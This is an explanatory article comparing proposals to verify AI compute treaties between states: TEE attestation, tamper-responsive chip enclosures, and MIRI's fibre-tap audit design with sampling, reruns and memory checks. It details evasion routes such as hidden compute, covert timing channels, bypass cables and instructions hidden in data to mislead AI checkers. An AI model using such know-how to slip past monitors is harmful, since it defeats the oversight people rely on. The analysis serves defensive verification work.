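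Another remedy is an enclosure that reacts to tampering. In a proposal called FlexHEG, an extra processor inside such an enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. According to the proposal, reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, sometimes without warning. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits.

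Ansari argues that these protections don't have to be perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on making tampering detectable. Similarly, a state might alter a few AI chips, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive and could leave evidence for inspectors to find.

That is a good argument about attacks on individual chips, because if each chip has its own key, faking reports from a whole data centre would require many separate attacks. Separate keys offer less protection against a dishonest chip maker, which could certify any number of false keys or put the same hidden flaw in every chip it makes. Ansari also considers tampering during design or manufacture the more serious danger from a state.

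### The case for building on TEEs

Gloria Z, writing as a fellow in a programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks governments could build on products companies already sell. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs because customers want privacy. An inspector could check a server's attestation much as a user's phone does. If the attested software also had to apply safety filters and log every job, the inspector could review that software without reading anyone's conversations.

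This would make it possible to enforce AI rules and protect privacy at the same time, and companies would pay for part of the engineering to meet commercial demand. But they have less reason to pay for protection against a hostile state, because few customers need it.

Ansari's review rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates remote attestation that builds on today's commercial TEEs as near-term. Attestation that could withstand a state with physical access still requires research and development, as do TEEs that could prove to a regulator what work an AI chip had done.

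Ansari, relying on an earlier source, says TEEs on GPUs can't yet protect a job spread over several GPUs. Nvidia's newer chips can now protect a job on up to eight, but the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Ansari concludes that TEEs are better suited to small, bounded checks than to verifying a whole training run.

Even perfect attestation of one virtual machine would not reveal a second one doing forbidden work on the same server. Gloria Z estimates what a state could do with a small hidden share of its computing power. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the state secretly uses 1% of this capacity:

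100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, reaching 10^24 operations takes about 116 days. A treaty drafted by MIRI uses 10^24 as its strict threshold for training. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the computing power in a data centre of this size, which Gloria Z considers an unsolved problem.

One answer would be a chip that counts its own operations in a way the owner can't alter. Ansari's future treaty would rely mainly on such counters, inspections and proofs of how a developer trained a model. But the review cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, when the review appeared, they would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

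Governments may not have that long. They can require new features in AI chips partly because three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate advanced manufacturing. Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario, or 2036 in an optimistic one. The United States and its allies also hold most of it, and China might reject the required features for that reason alone.

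### Following a request through MIRI's design

Cankaya, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, assumes that neither state will trust the other's chips. Each side treats any processor it didn't make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspecting it. The evidence comes from the cables that connect the AI chips to the outside world, so verification doesn't rely on attestations from the chips themselves.

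Say the United States is checking a Chinese data centre. China divides its AI chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored fibre-optic cables. The system then creates a record of everything that passes:

1. A request reaches the group through a cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way.
2. An American device called a network tap receives a copy of the traffic and hashes it in small batches. The tap can't be reprogrammed and doesn't interpret the data.
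3. China calculates the same hashes from its own copy and compares them with the tap's output, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
4. The hashes go to the United States. China keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what it says each part contains.

The hashes commit China to one account of what happened without revealing that account. The United States can therefore ask about a job months later, perhaps with better analysis software than it had when the job ran. To disguise a forbidden job, a state would have to anticipate what future software could detect.

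The audit takes place in a sealed group of computers inside the Chinese data centre, which might fill as few as three server racks:

1. The United States chooses some hashes at random and sends them in through a one-way link.
2. China supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model's weights, the type of chip and the number of requests it processed together.
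3. At least three separate computer systems receive the same data. China trusts one of them, the United States another and a third party the third.
4. Each system confirms that the data match the hashes, then reruns the model to see whether it produces the recorded answer.
5. Each system checks whether the job followed the rules. It might confirm that the model was on the approved list and use an AI program to judge whether someone was using the model for fraud.
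6. The systems compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. Both governments receive the same result.

If the systems find no violation, the result might contain only the hashes that the United States asked about. If they find one, the result could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Users' messages and the model's weights stay in the data centre.

China fails the audit if it can't produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, China may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, they release nothing and the two sides investigate. An American system could leak information by disagreeing on purpose, since each blocked result would pass one bit to the United States. To limit this, Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of blocked results.

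### How the design prevents cheating and leaks

Some parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect. An optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two, can be made of just fused fibres. It has no electronics that could hide a malicious function, so either side can check it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Splitters let each state see exactly what the other's devices send. Data diodes enforce the one-way links.

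An American tap could also send the correct hashes but hide a message in the timing of its light pulses. To prevent this, a Chinese device converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as new light with different timing. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the American side, which can check that the Chinese device hasn't changed the hashes.

The computers check one another, so no country's machine can leak data or announce a false verdict by itself. This works only if the three systems have different weaknesses, so their builders would need to use different suppliers and share little code.

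Rerunning a large model also requires fast chips, which a state may not be able to make at home. Cankaya proposes pairing a fast, untrusted chip with a small, simple device that the state built itself. The device gives the chip the inputs to a calculation but withholds the other side's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't pass the check by copying it.

Physical monitoring keeps China from bypassing the taps with a hidden cable or radio link, which would let a group of AI chips do work that never appears in the record. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and filters would block signals sent along power lines. Cankaya thinks these measures could realistically hold hidden communication below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate it. The auditing computers need stricter protection because even a few leaked bits of a secret could matter, but they fill only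 three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation. Cankaya expects that a state would break an agreement it had signed only if it thought it could do so secretly, so a high enough chance of exposure could deter it.

Cankaya describes a backup plan in which zero-knowledge proofs replace the auditing computers. In an example using a model with 13 billion parameters, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 100 of the GPUs produce proofs for about 11,000 requests chosen at random. If none of the proofs fails, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet.

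However, 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests. A secret operation that needed only 5,000 requests in one day would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample. If it ran daily for a year, the chance would rise to nearly 70%, provided the audit recognised the forbidden use. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing large or sustained violations than a brief cyberattack.

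### Costs and unfinished engineering

| | TEEs in AI chips | MIRI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a state must trust | The chip makers and whoever controls their keys | Its own devices, the optical parts it has inspected and the site's guards |
| Use with existing chips | Only chips with TEEs, which don't yet meet the standard a treaty needs | Intended to work with any existing AI chips |
| Cost | Little loss of speed in current products; no figure for chips that resist a state | A target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1% |
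| Time | About five and a half to eight years for new on-chip mechanisms | A target of weeks or months to deploy; nobody has built the whole system |

Cankaya's figures for cost and time are goals, not results from a trial. The estimated cost of the taps assumes that total traffic on the monitored cables is at most about 100 times the traffic from users' requests and answers. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of this ratio in an AI data centre.

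Several parts still need to be built or tested. Engineers don't yet know whether splitters will work reliably on the fastest links. An existing device removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it uses a reprogrammed commercial switch, and a treaty would probably need fixed circuitry instead. Cankaya has reproduced a model's calculations exactly, but only for Qwen3 4B, a small model, and with software that wasn't built for speed. The AI programs that check for forbidden uses would also have to resist instructions that a cheating state hid in the data.

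Training is harder to monitor than answering requests. The chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to either treat a whole cluster as one group or tap much faster internal links. This is a serious limitation, since many proposed agreements focus on training.

Memory checks could help reveal hidden work. An inspector's device would fill a machine's spare memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. Reading from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. A machine that had secretly used the space for something else would have to fetch the data from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds, and would answer too late. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes and interrupt normal work. Nobody has yet shown that such a device can tell one server's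 memory from another's over a data-centre network.

Neither approach covers a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Ruiloba Portilla describes ways to look for one, including satellite images, whistleblowers and chip tracking that starts at the factory. But satellites can miss a well-disguised or underground site, and chips sold before tracking began are hard to trace. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An agreement would therefore begin with many chips whose locations the United States doesn't know.

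### What the two camps disagree about

Cankaya's main objection to TEEs is that no company can credibly promise to resist its own government. Cankaya therefore thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make AI chips that rival states can both trust. Gloria Z accepts that chipmakers' control of the keys is a major weakness but expects open chip designs to reduce it. Projects such as OpenTitan already publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products use them. An open design lets outsiders look for mistakes and deliberate back doors, but they also need a way to confirm that the factory followed the design. Cankaya's doubts seem justified for at least the next few years.

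Objections to MIRI's design concern its intrusiveness. China would have to let American devices copy all the traffic on the monitored cables and allow foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings, and the United States would have to accept the same. Gloria Z would rather check how software handles data than inspect the data. In MIRI's design, people's messages stay in the building, but machines still read a random sample of them. TEEs with remote controls also raise a sovereignty problem, because countries that import chips won't want a foreign government to be able to turn those chips off.

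The choice also depends on what an agreement would limit. Counting operations could help enforce a ceiling on the size of training runs, though Ansari acknowledges that such ceilings become less useful as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Cankaya thinks totals aren't enough to tell whether a country is running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a forbidden purpose, so the taps record individual jobs. Recording jobs makes the system more adaptable but also gives each side more reason to fear a leak.

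If the two governments wanted a verified limit soon, MIRI's design would probably be the better starting point, because it doesn't depend on a new generation of chips or on trust in chipmakers. TEEs could add further protection. But MIRI's design needs a large trial, with teams on both sides trying to defeat it, before either government could safely rely on it.

A trial would also show how often suspicious results occur when neither side is cheating. A hash might fail to match because a state cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or because of an error in the checking software. Dismissing every mismatch as a malfunction would always give a cheating state an excuse, while treating every mismatch as a violation would produce false alarms that soon destroyed the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to decide in advance how an investigation would proceed and how much more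 each would have to disclose at every stage, but leaves the details to later work.
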